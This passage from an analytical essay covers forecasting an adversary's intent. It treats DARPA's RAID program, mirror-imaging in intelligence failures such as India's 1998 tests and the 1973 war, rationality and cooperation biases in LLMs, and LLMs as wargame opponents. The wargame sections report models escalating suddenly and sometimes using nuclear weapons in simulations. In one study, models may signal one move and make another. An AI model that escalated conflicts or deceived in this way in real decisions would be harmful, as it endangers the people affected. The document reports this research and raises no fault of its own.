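RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) was the most ambitious public attempt to turn these ideas into a military tool. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the program from 2004 to 2008.

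An earlier Army planning tool, CADET, shows why RAID needed a live opponent for its tests. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe a blind comparison in which nine officers graded battle plans from CADET and from human staffs. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the humans 4.4, a statistically insignificant difference. CADET applied stored rules about how an enemy reacts to each kind of action. It did not look ahead, although its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves in advance.

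RAID was meant to predict the next half hour or more of a city battle between American infantry and insurgents. It had two main parts. The adversarial reasoning module predicted what the enemy would do. One half of this module came close to inverse planning. It estimated each enemy team's state of mind using a network of probabilities that linked actions, emotions and goals, and it dropped explanations that did not fit the team's behaviour. The other half treated the battle as a game and searched for good moves for both sides. The deception reasoning module looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces, partly by weighing a deception's drawbacks for the enemy against its benefits if it worked.

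*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the two 2005 experiments. In each game, a Blue commander led 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 three-man Red teams in a simulated city. Five experienced wargamers ran Red and could do as they liked. The commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations and two intelligence experts. The order varied, and Red never knew whether it was facing the software or the staff.

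The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. This is weak evidence that RAID was better than the staff, since a fair coin would land heads 11 or more times in 18 tosses about 24% of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 points and the staff 72.3. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81%, well below the usual 95% threshold. The results suggest that RAID did about as well as four experts, which was the goal for that phase, but they don't show that it did better.

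The score also measured forecasting only indirectly, because it combined progress on the mission, Red losses, Blue losses and harm to civilians. RAID recommended Blue moves as well as predicting Red ones, and the commanders had to follow its general advice. A program with good tactics and mediocre forecasts could therefore have won some of these games.

RAID's advantage was clearer in predicting movement. On average, the staff's predictions of where Red teams would go were off by twice as much as RAID's. RAID also picked out "emotional" enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. In one game it labelled a team on Blue's flank cowardly, the commander left the flank unreinforced, and the team never attacked. However, the organisers had told certain Red teams which emotions to act out, so the result may not carry over to real insurgents.

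In these experiments, both sides could also see the location, strength and movement of every unit. Nothing was hidden, so the deception module could look only for feints. Red attempted nine, of which RAID spotted four and the staff three. The difference of one feint means very little. Even RAID's four are hard to interpret without a count of false alerts, because a program that flagged every movement would have caught all nine.

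In later experiments, described in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016), Blue began without most of this information and knew about only 20–25% of the Red force. Kott and Milks drew circles around the places where RAID or the staff thought Red's units were, and enlarged them until they contained half of the real positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for 60% of the staff's. It was within 50 metres in 33.9% of cases for RAID and 9.6% for the staff.

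This is a large advantage, though the method may have overstated it somewhat. The experiment's log recorded RAID's estimates every minute, while the staff entered new ones about every 15 minutes. More importantly, the test measured estimates of Red's current positions. Kott and Milks left out the module that predicted what Red would do next. Their figures therefore show that a program can find hidden fighters better than experts can, but provide little evidence about whether it can tell what the fighters intend.

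According to *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015), the staff made errors because officers often settled on a pattern they had seen before and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross mistakes when Red tried something new. Staffs that conferred more also tended to have less accurate estimates. The chapter reports that commanders did better in battle when their estimates of Red's situation and intent were more accurate, but again the measure of accuracy was the distance between estimated and actual locations.

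Kott and Milks report that the Army was adopting RAID for its intelligence and command systems, and that a company commander had used it from a vehicle during live exercises. These results do not support using such a program to judge whether a government will start a war, because RAID forecast the next 30 minutes of a battle that had already begun, against an enemy known to be hostile.

### An opponent who knows the model

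The softmax formula describes an opponent who cares about an action's effects on the world, not what an observer will conclude from it. An opponent who knows they are being watched can run the inference in reverse and choose the action that will lead the observer to believe what the opponent wants. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* uses this method to make animated characters' goals clear to an audience, but an attacker can also use it to hide their own goals.

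The analysts who thought that a bluffer would mass troops with a probability of only 0.05 might also have their program watch for large, announced exercises near the border. Suppose they expect an exercise from 10% of attackers and 50% of bluffers. An attacker who knows these figures will bring in the troops as part of an exercise. The products are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for attack and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for bluff, so the forecast falls from 10% to about 2%, and the analysts would have done better to ignore the exercise.

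They can fix the model by considering what an attacker who knew about it would do. If every such attacker would use an exercise as cover, the first likelihood rises from 0.1 to 1 and the forecast becomes 18%. The attacker can respond by holding exercises exactly as often as a bluffer would, and in the same way. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the exercise is as uninformative as the KGB's reports about blood donors. The forecast returns to 10%, and better analysis of the exercise cannot improve it.

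Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a market in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. Buyers who knew that a seller was studying their choices chose in ways that revealed less about what they wanted. Suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or disregard those choices.

However, perfect imitation is hard to keep up. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes an earlier result about an agent that crosses a map while hiding its destination from a naive observer. Every route has a last deceptive point, and within a certain distance of the goal the agent does best to stop pretending and head straight there. Similarly, an invading army must eventually issue live ammunition and cross the border. The most useful signs are therefore actions that a harmless opponent would find too burdensome or pointless to take, but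 these may appear only hours before the attack.

An observer can also fail to infer an opponent's intentions because the opponent reasons more deeply than it does. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study agents that model each other to a limited depth, where one reasons about its opponent, the opponent reasons about that reasoning, and so on. The agent that reasons less deeply cannot correctly infer the other's intentions, because it cannot represent the true explanation of the other's behaviour. People may not notice that they are in this position because, as Gurney points out, they usually start by assuming that an opponent is about as sophisticated as they are.

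The shallower agent can still notice that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues gave it a second program that compares the opponent's behaviour with what the agent's own model predicts. When the mismatch becomes too large, the agent stops trusting its model and switches to a defensive strategy, such as refusing a deal that looks good. In two simulated games, this made outcomes fairer and reduced exploitation. The alarm shows that the model is wrong, but it does not reveal what the opponent wants. It also needs a series of moves to compare, and a surprise attack may provide very few. (The games had many rounds, as does the work of Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, where the observer learns as well.)

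*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates agents that include overly cautious ones, which mistake an honest partner for a deceptive one and lose as a result. It is unsafe either to believe whatever an opponent shows or to assume the opposite. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans defended Calais too heavily while the real invasion went to Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) compares this with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy has read that a show of force is a sign of weakness, so he takes that road and is caught. The paper attributes such successes to players who are not fully rational, whom rational players can exploit.

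One method that Kott and Ownby considered for RAID was to identify which explanation of the enemy's behaviour would help the enemy most if the friendly side believed it, and to treat that explanation with extra care. This is a good way to decide where to send the next reconnaissance flight, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the probability of attack, because a government with no plans to attack also wants its neighbours to believe that it has none.

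## Mirror-imaging in analysts and in models

Analysts who know little about how a foreign government makes decisions can always guess based on what they would do themselves. Richards Heuer wrote the standard account of this habit for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986, and the agency published it as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). Its chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* describes mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. For example, an analyst is mirror-imaging when they start a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government."

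Heuer concedes that analysts sometimes have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but says they should never put much confidence in the result. In 1977 American agencies saw evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against whom it could effectively use a nuclear weapon. They were judging South Africa's interests by an American standard, and Heuer notes that those who knew least about the country were especially likely to do so.

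Jack Davis, who spent decades at the CIA, argues in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts* (2008) that veteran analysts have some reason to resent the charge of mirror-imaging, because they have spent years studying foreign leaders' speeches, biographies and habits. He thinks they make the error when that knowledge runs out and they fill the gaps with what they, "as American-trained rationalists", think would make sense to the leader. In 1962, for example, they thought the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. They later learned that he had seen a greater risk to his hold on power in refusing his generals' demands to reduce America's nuclear lead.

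Analysts can therefore project their values, their way of calculating, or both. In the softmax formula, projecting their values distorts Q, which measures how well each action serves the opponent's goals, while projecting their own carefulness makes β too high. The two mistakes need different corrections.

### India's nuclear tests in 1998

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. American intelligence gave no warning before India began a new series of tests on 11 May 1998. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, describes the evidence analysts had. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had come to power that March with a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Late in 1995, American agencies had detected preparations at the Pokharan test site, and many observers believed that American protests had persuaded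 India to stop.

David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure for the CIA's director and blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". American officials had assumed that the BJP would go back on its manifesto once in office, as Western parties often do. They also assumed that no government would give up economic benefits in order to test. Heuer's chapter attributes the surprise to this second assumption, the mistaken belief that fear of American sanctions would deter India.

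These assumptions led analysts to discount evidence that was suggestive but not overwhelming. Indian leaders had told American officials that they were reviewing their whole security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. They kept the plan among a few people and hid the work from satellites, possibly using what they had learned about American surveillance from the 1995 protest. Activity at the site had gone on for years, so analysts needed to notice what was unusual about the last few days. When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah said "about equal". Mirror-imaging probably did the most harm earlier, by making a test seem too unlikely to justify more satellite time and more analysts.

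### Israel's "concept" before the 1973 war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had not mobilised its reserves. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had Scud missiles as a deterrent and long-range aircraft that could destroy the Israeli Air Force, a theory that became known as "the concept". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, criticised the analysts' "persistent adherence" to this assumption.

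Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) explains that Israelis thought of victory in purely military terms and expected Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to do the same. By that standard, he could win only by reconquering the territory Egypt lost in 1967, which he could not do. Sadat instead aimed to take some ground by surprise and hold it for a few days, because the superpowers might then step in and force Israel to negotiate.

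American analysts made the same mistake. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes the evidence they had. One September report said that Egypt and Syria had planned a joint operation and would move their forces under the guise of training. Another, on 29 September, said that Syria planned to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, that three had finished deploying, and that brigade commanders already had their orders. On the day the war began, an American assessment still said that a military initiative made "little sense" for Egypt.

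A National Intelligence Estimate had already given the correct explanation in May 1973, when it said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". A later CIA summary says the agency's analysts did not explore the possibility that leaders might risk defeat for political ends, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. In October, analysts went back to their own reasoning even though they had been able to describe Sadat's in May. They had some excuse, because he had repeatedly threatened war for two years without starting one.

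The concept was only partly projection. *A Failure of Intelligence*, a book review in the Washington Free Beacon, traces it to Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian who spied for Israel. It seems to have described Egyptian thinking accurately until 1972, when Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the equipment he had. Davis adds that Sadat's government then encouraged the old belief as part of its deception. Mirror-imaging may explain why the concept outlived the policy it described, since the concept also matched what Israelis and Americans considered sensible.

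Some historians doubt that the theory mattered so much. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders and that they had decided long before, for political reasons, not to launch a pre-emptive strike. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the theory as the sort of working assumption that every organisation needs. The forecast was still wrong, but if Kipnis is right, a better one would have changed less than most accounts suggest.

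Heuer cites a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five cases in which analysts failed to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever reports of preparations conflicted with a broad assumption about the opponent, the analysts kept the assumption. Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give the reports more weight. His cases cannot show how much more, because he chose only failures. In an unknown number of other crises, including Sadat's earlier threats, analysts trusted the assumption over the alarming reports and were right.

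### How a program acquires the error

Mirror-imaging enters a model most directly when designers write their own assumptions in as rules, as the KGB did when it treated American superiority as a warning of attack. An Israeli team building a game-theoretic model in 1973 would probably have given Egypt a large negative payoff for a war it was bound to lose. The program would then have predicted no attack, no matter how many divisions reached the canal. This form of the error is at least easy to inspect, because a critic can find the payoff in the table and dispute it.

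The assumption is harder to see when it enters through labels. Suppose the same team had trained a classifier on Egyptian troop movements since 1967, each labelled by the team's own analysts as an exercise or as preparation for war. Almost all the labels would have been "exercise", most of them correctly, and the program would probably have classified the October movements the same way. Testing it against more of the analysts' labels would not have exposed the problem, because those labels would have contained the same mistakes.

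LLMs can pick up assumptions from their training text. Much of that text is in English, and much of its material on a closed country like North Korea comes from outsiders, so a model asked to reason as Pyongyang may reproduce foreign commentary. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest that because books and articles are edited to remove mistakes and bad arguments, a model trained on them may overestimate how well people reason.

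Developers then train models further on human ratings. Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that raters reward answers that match how they expect people to act, which may differ from how people do act. Training a model to be agreeable could also make it too ready to expect cooperation. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs were more inclined to cooperate than people were, and that they behaved more alike.

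Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, provides more direct evidence by comparing versions of the same models with and without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a game about contributing to a common pot, the tuned versions gave more in the first round and still gave more in the second half. These were fairly small models from the Qwen 2.5 family, and they were choosing their own moves rather than forecasting someone else's, so the study doesn't show whether the same training makes a model underestimate a foreign government's hostility.

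### Predicting how people gamble

Liu and colleagues tested whether LLMs can predict human decisions in a setting where the answer is known. Each problem offers a choice between two gambles, such as a certain $5 and a 60% chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so these two have expected values of $5 and $6. Someone who always maximises expected value would take the second, but many people prefer the certain $5.

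The human answers came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 such problems, of which the researchers used 9,831. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The researchers asked five LLMs to reason step by step and then predict what a participant would choose. They measured how well the predictions correlated with people's choices and with the choice that had the higher expected value, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

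| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

All five models' predictions were closer to expected-value reasoning than to what people did. The gap was mostly wider in more capable models. Between the weakest model and GPT-4o, the correlation with expected value rose by 0.37, while the correlation with people's behavior rose by only 0.15. The results were much the same when the researchers asked the models to simulate a participant by choosing for themselves.

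Telling a model to reason step by step had mixed results. Without this reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had a slightly lower correlation with people's choices (0.60), but also a smaller average squared error (0.14 against 0.16). These predictions had a different flaw, since in some cases they didn't seem to depend on the probabilities at all.

The format explains only part of the gap. A model that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose alike, whereas people usually split. But the pattern was similar when the researchers asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble.

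The ways people depart from expected value also matter in war. Liu and colleagues summarise the classic finding that people tend to avoid risk when they will probably gain and seek it when they will probably lose. According to Davis, Sadat was convinced in 1973 that he would lose power if he did not risk a war. A forecaster who expected him to maximise expected value would have underestimated the chance that he would gamble. But small bets in an online experiment are very different from a war cabinet's decisions, and a group of officials with weeks to prepare may calculate more carefully than one person choosing between gambles.

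### Why the output sounds right

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues studied the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They borrowed a 2017 study by Jern and colleagues in which people saw another person's 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. Another version used electric shocks instead of sweets.

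People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that treats the chooser as almost perfectly rational. People therefore interpret others as if they chose rationally, even though they themselves depart from rational choice in regular ways. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for the sweets and 0.87 for the shocks. For the shocks, its rankings were closer to people's than to those of any rational model the researchers tried.

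An analyst who checks a model's account of an opponent by asking whether it sounds plausible is comparing it with her own inference, which probably rests on the same assumption. Agreement between the two would reassure her even if both were wrong. In October 1973 the Americans were similarly reassured that the Israelis, who were closest to the scene, agreed with them.

No one asked people to predict the same gambles, so the study does not show that a human analyst would have done better. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were. The models date from 2024, but the more capable ones followed expected value more closely, so there is no particular reason to think that capability alone has since solved the problem.

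Training on human choices can solve this problem, at least for gambles. Liu and colleagues report that Binz and Schulz trained an LLM on the choices13k data and that it predicted choices about as accurately as purpose-built machine learning models. Teo cites work by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT-4 reproduced the spread of human choices across games of trust, fairness and cooperation, although it leaned towards generosity. LLMs can therefore imitate people in some familiar settings without special training and in others after seeing thousands of examples, but intelligence services do not have that many examples of decisions by foreign cabinets.

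### How deeply newer models reason about others

Level-k reasoning is another way to compare models with people. In a common test, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. With unlimited reasoning, everyone would pick 0.

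People's first guesses average about 37. Teo cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3. If the other players average 37, the best guess is about 25, so the models would have done better by reasoning fewer steps ahead. A model that reasons this way about a real government may prepare for a cleverer opponent than the one it faces.

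Teo's own experiments suggest that models may pick a level without working it out from the game. In the common-pot game, four players have 20 tokens each round, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A player always earns more by keeping tokens, and people who start by giving about half tend to give less over ten rounds. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models kept contributing even when Teo told them which round was the last. A forecaster with this habit would be slow to notice an opponent losing patience.

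Other models behave differently. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that tested 25 models on 38 games. The models did stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game, and rates of cooperation varied 48-fold between models. These results make it unsafe to assume that LLMs in general are too trusting. They also mean that an agency that replaces one model with another may get different forecasts even if the opponent has not changed.

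The most useful result for intent forecasting comes from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026), which uses games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move, so that the move reveals the depth. In one game, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers from a well-known version of the game so that models could not just recall the published answer.

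In one test, four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, played against opponents at ten levels of reasoning depth. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate at every level, well past the four or so steps that people manage. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that varied between games. Their mistakes came mostly from choosing the wrong number of steps, and rarely from miscalculating the best reply. Models that explicitly reasoned about the opponent's thinking did much better.

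Current models thus seem good at predicting what a given kind of opponent would do, but much worse at inferring an opponent's kind from its behaviour. Intelligence services mostly need help with the second task.

### The opposite error

Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that an opponent is nothing like them. The CIA's history of 1973 lists a belief that Arabs were ill-suited to modern warfare and could not deceive analysts well enough to launch a surprise attack. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, gives a cruder version of this belief, in which people who could not queue for a bus could hardly cross the Suez Canal undetected. INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* shows that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also relied on ideas about the weakness of Arab society when he explained in July 1973 why war was unlikely. Analysts thus thought an attack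 less likely for two reasons that were hard to reconcile: they considered Sadat too sensible to start a war he would lose, and they considered his army too incompetent to start a war well.

Neither error always leads to a missed threat. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, mirror-imaging made Saddam Hussein look more dangerous than he was. American analysts took his evasiveness as a sign that he had banned weapons, since a leader without them would presumably have proved it. Davis writes that Saddam was more afraid of Iran learning that he had none.

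Correcting one error can easily produce the other. After a surprise attack, analysts learn that the opponent does not reason as they do, but not how it does reason. They may be tempted to conclude that it is irrational, which in the softmax formula means setting β near 0, so that new evidence stops affecting the forecast. Or they may be tempted to conclude that it is set on war, which means raising the prior. In the border example, raising the prior for attack from 10% to 50% would lift the first analysts' forecast from 25% to 75% on the same satellite pictures.

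Something like this may have happened in Israel. Military intelligence there did not believe in 1973 that Sadat would attack. When he flew to Israel in 1977 to begin peace talks, it thought the visit might be part of a deception.

In 1973, analysts would have done better to keep assuming that Sadat was rational and revise their assumptions about what he stood to gain. According to the CIA's history, attacking Israel may have been irrational on purely military grounds but still a rational way to restore Arab prestige or force other countries to intervene. A side experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a cruder correction, assuming irrationality, can appear to work. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices between gambles instead of people's, its predictions became less rational and came closer to what the human participants had chosen. An agency that told its model to treat an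 opponent as irrational might likewise see its scores improve without learning what the opponent wanted.

### Opponent models for a particular country

One remedy is to give a program the opponent's own values, drawn from regional experts, local-language sources or leadership profiles. Jeremiah recommended something similar for human analysts, including advice from people who had lived in the country. Zhang and Sarkar's results offer some support, since their models did well once they had a correct description of the opponent. But a correct description is hard to get, and a model that follows instructions well will follow a stereotyped description just as closely.

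Tests of such tailoring give mixed results. Liu and colleagues assigned demographic profiles to the people whose gambles the models were predicting, and the models still predicted more rational choices than people make. Teo cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which a model given demographic descriptions reproduced how different groups answer questions. A profile may help a model imitate what a group typically says more than it helps the model predict how the group's members choose under risk. Neither study involved a foreign leader, whereas a test of the CIA's virtual presidents would.

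History provides a harsher test of country-specific models, because intelligence experts have long relied on their own mental models of the countries they study. In August 1978 the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran said that the country was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'pre-revolutionary' situation". The shah fell five months later. The analyst had worked on Iran for more than twenty years, spoke Farsi and had visited several times. Davis calls this the paradox of expertise, in which people who know a country's normal patterns well are often the slowest to accept that something abnormal is happening. Outside experts can be wrong too. Best quotes a respected scholar of India who wrote after the 1998 election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise Washington "by going openly nuclear".

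Experts can change their minds in time. Brookings describes how Aharon Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1967, had thought Egypt was too busy with the war in Yemen to attack, but dropped this view within days when he saw how the Egyptian air force was deploying.

Culture may be the wrong thing to model. Sadat changed his strategy in 1972 while Egyptian culture stayed the same, and an Israeli theory that came from inside the Egyptian government became wrong within months. Davis's explanations of Khrushchev, Sadat and Saddam depend very little on national character. In each case the leader was weighing a danger that American analysts had underrated, which for Khrushchev and Sadat was losing power at home. Three cases chosen because analysts got them wrong cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a profile of an opponent should include a dated record of what its leader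 currently fears losing.

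## Language models as stand-in opponents in wargames

A program that plays a country needs some version of that country's outlook. In the early 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote such outlooks down as rules. Its Strategy Assessment Center built a global wargame in which programs could replace any or all of the players (Bennett and Davis, *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, 1984). RAND called the Soviet player Red Agent and the American one Blue Agent. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) says both followed rules of thumb that analysts could read and change as they worked. Other rules, called "analytic war plans", set the range of strategies each agent could choose from.

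The designers also wrote more than one version of Red, with different mindsets and military strategies, as Paul Davis describes in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989). Analysts could then see how far a result depended on the kind of opponent they had assumed. In most combat simulations of the time, that assumption was hidden in a script.

LLMs removed most of the labour of scripting Red, the opposing side. An LLM can play Red from a paragraph of description, respond to moves that no designer listed and give reasons for its choices in ordinary prose. But nobody can look up the rule that made Red attack, or change that rule without affecting the rest of Red's behaviour. Designers describe Red's mindset in the prompt, and only an experiment can show whether that description affects how Red plays.

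### Three claims about an artificial opponent

People who recommend an LLM as a wargame opponent may be claiming that it plays well, meaning that it achieves the goals the game sets. They may instead be claiming that it plays like people, meaning that its choices resemble those of human players in the same role, or that it predicts a particular government, meaning that its moves match what, say, Beijing would do.

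Wins and losses can show that a model plays well, and comparing its choices with those of people in the same games can show that it plays like them. Only a comparison with a government's actual decisions can show that it predicts that government. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. For example, a model that chose exactly as American officers do when they play Red would play like people, but it would repeat every mistake those officers make about the opponent.

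Early research on LLMs in wargames was mostly about safety and tested none of these claims. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five LLMs play all eight countries in an invented world, in separate games. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and another LLM then described the consequences. All five models escalated in some games, often suddenly, and most did so even when the story began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

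The policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* reports that GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models, and the only one that developers had not trained on human ratings. An agency would be unlikely to deploy a raw text predictor like this, but the other four models also escalated. The experiment had no human players, no winner and no real government to compare with, so it can't show whether any of this aggression was a mistake. The same model also played all eight countries, so each was reacting to copies of itself, unlike real countries.

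### Comparisons with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLMs play wargames like people. They put 214 people with national security backgrounds into 48 teams, which advised the American president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon while small Chinese militia boats confronted an American carrier group. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings, and each simulated a whole team, including its discussion.

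The game offered 21 actions over the two moves. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of them, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was closest to the experts by this count, but the count treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats, and an error in that decision could matter more than matching the experts on 16 actions.

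Lamparth and colleagues then changed the descriptions of the simulated players. They tried different mixes of age, gender and profession, and finally described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any action, for any of the three models. Telling one of these models that the enemy commander was reckless would therefore probably have changed its decisions little. In the simulated discussions, the players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players must argue their way to an agreement did not help.

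These models are now old, and newer ones may respond better to a description. The models in Zhang and Sarkar's 2026 study adjusted accurately when told how deeply an opponent reasoned. Better models would not remove the wargame study's other limit, which is that all its human and simulated players were advising Washington. Its results therefore apply only to stand-ins for Blue and don't show how well an LLM would play China.

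Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, included other governments, but their human players were students at American universities. The students worked in groups that represented countries or organisations in four exercises, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, received the same background material and menus.

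In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students on between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of decisions. In the second, the range was 16% (Mistral) to 33% (Gemini and ChatGPT). Picking at random from the same number of options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time, so the better models were clearly above chance in the first round, but in the second the models did about as well as random guessing.

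Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall in agreement as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people, but it may have simpler explanations in the study's design. The wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round, so it is missing from the second-round figures. The students also discussed the first-round results before choosing again. Under the published prompt, a model decides for every actor in both rounds in a single answer, so it had no results to respond to.

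It is also unclear how often a second group of students would have matched the first. If the two would have matched only half the time, a model scoring 0.54 would be as good a stand-in as another group of students. Even perfect agreement would show only that a model plays Russia as students in America do.

The reasons the models gave raise another doubt about using them as Red. Solopova and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these reasons into categories. Openly adversarial reasoning was rare, and the largest category, with about a third of the reasons, was strategic stability and de-escalation. That largest category is broad enough to include deterrence and the balance of power, so the models may have been less cooperative than its name suggests. Still, a Red that justifies every move as stabilizing gives Blue little practice against an opponent who wants to overturn the existing order.

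### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play a wargame they could win or lose, and asked them to forecast each other's moves. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

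Every turn followed the same sequence:

1. Reflection: the model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. Forecast: it named the action it expected from the opponent and gave its confidence.
3. Signal: it announced what it intended to do.
4. Action: it chose what to do, which could differ from the signal.

Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. Because each forecast was recorded before the model chose its action, Payne could score it against what the opponent did. That order doesn't prove that the forecast influenced the action, and Payne acknowledges that a model's stated reasons may be rationalisations.

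The models chose from 30 actions, described to them only in words. Payne gave each action a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. With some exceptions, the side whose action scored higher gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a territorial lead of five points ended the game.

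How well a model played depended on whether the game had a deadline. In the nine open-ended games, which could last 40 turns, Claude won all six of its games against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. In the 12 games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, Claude won two out of six and GPT-5.2 won six out of eight. These results are evidence only of how well each model played against two other LLMs, under rules that rewarded the side that escalated further.

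The forecasts were usually close. The table gives the average error on Payne's scale and the average amount by which a model's forecasts were too high or too low.

| Forecaster | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

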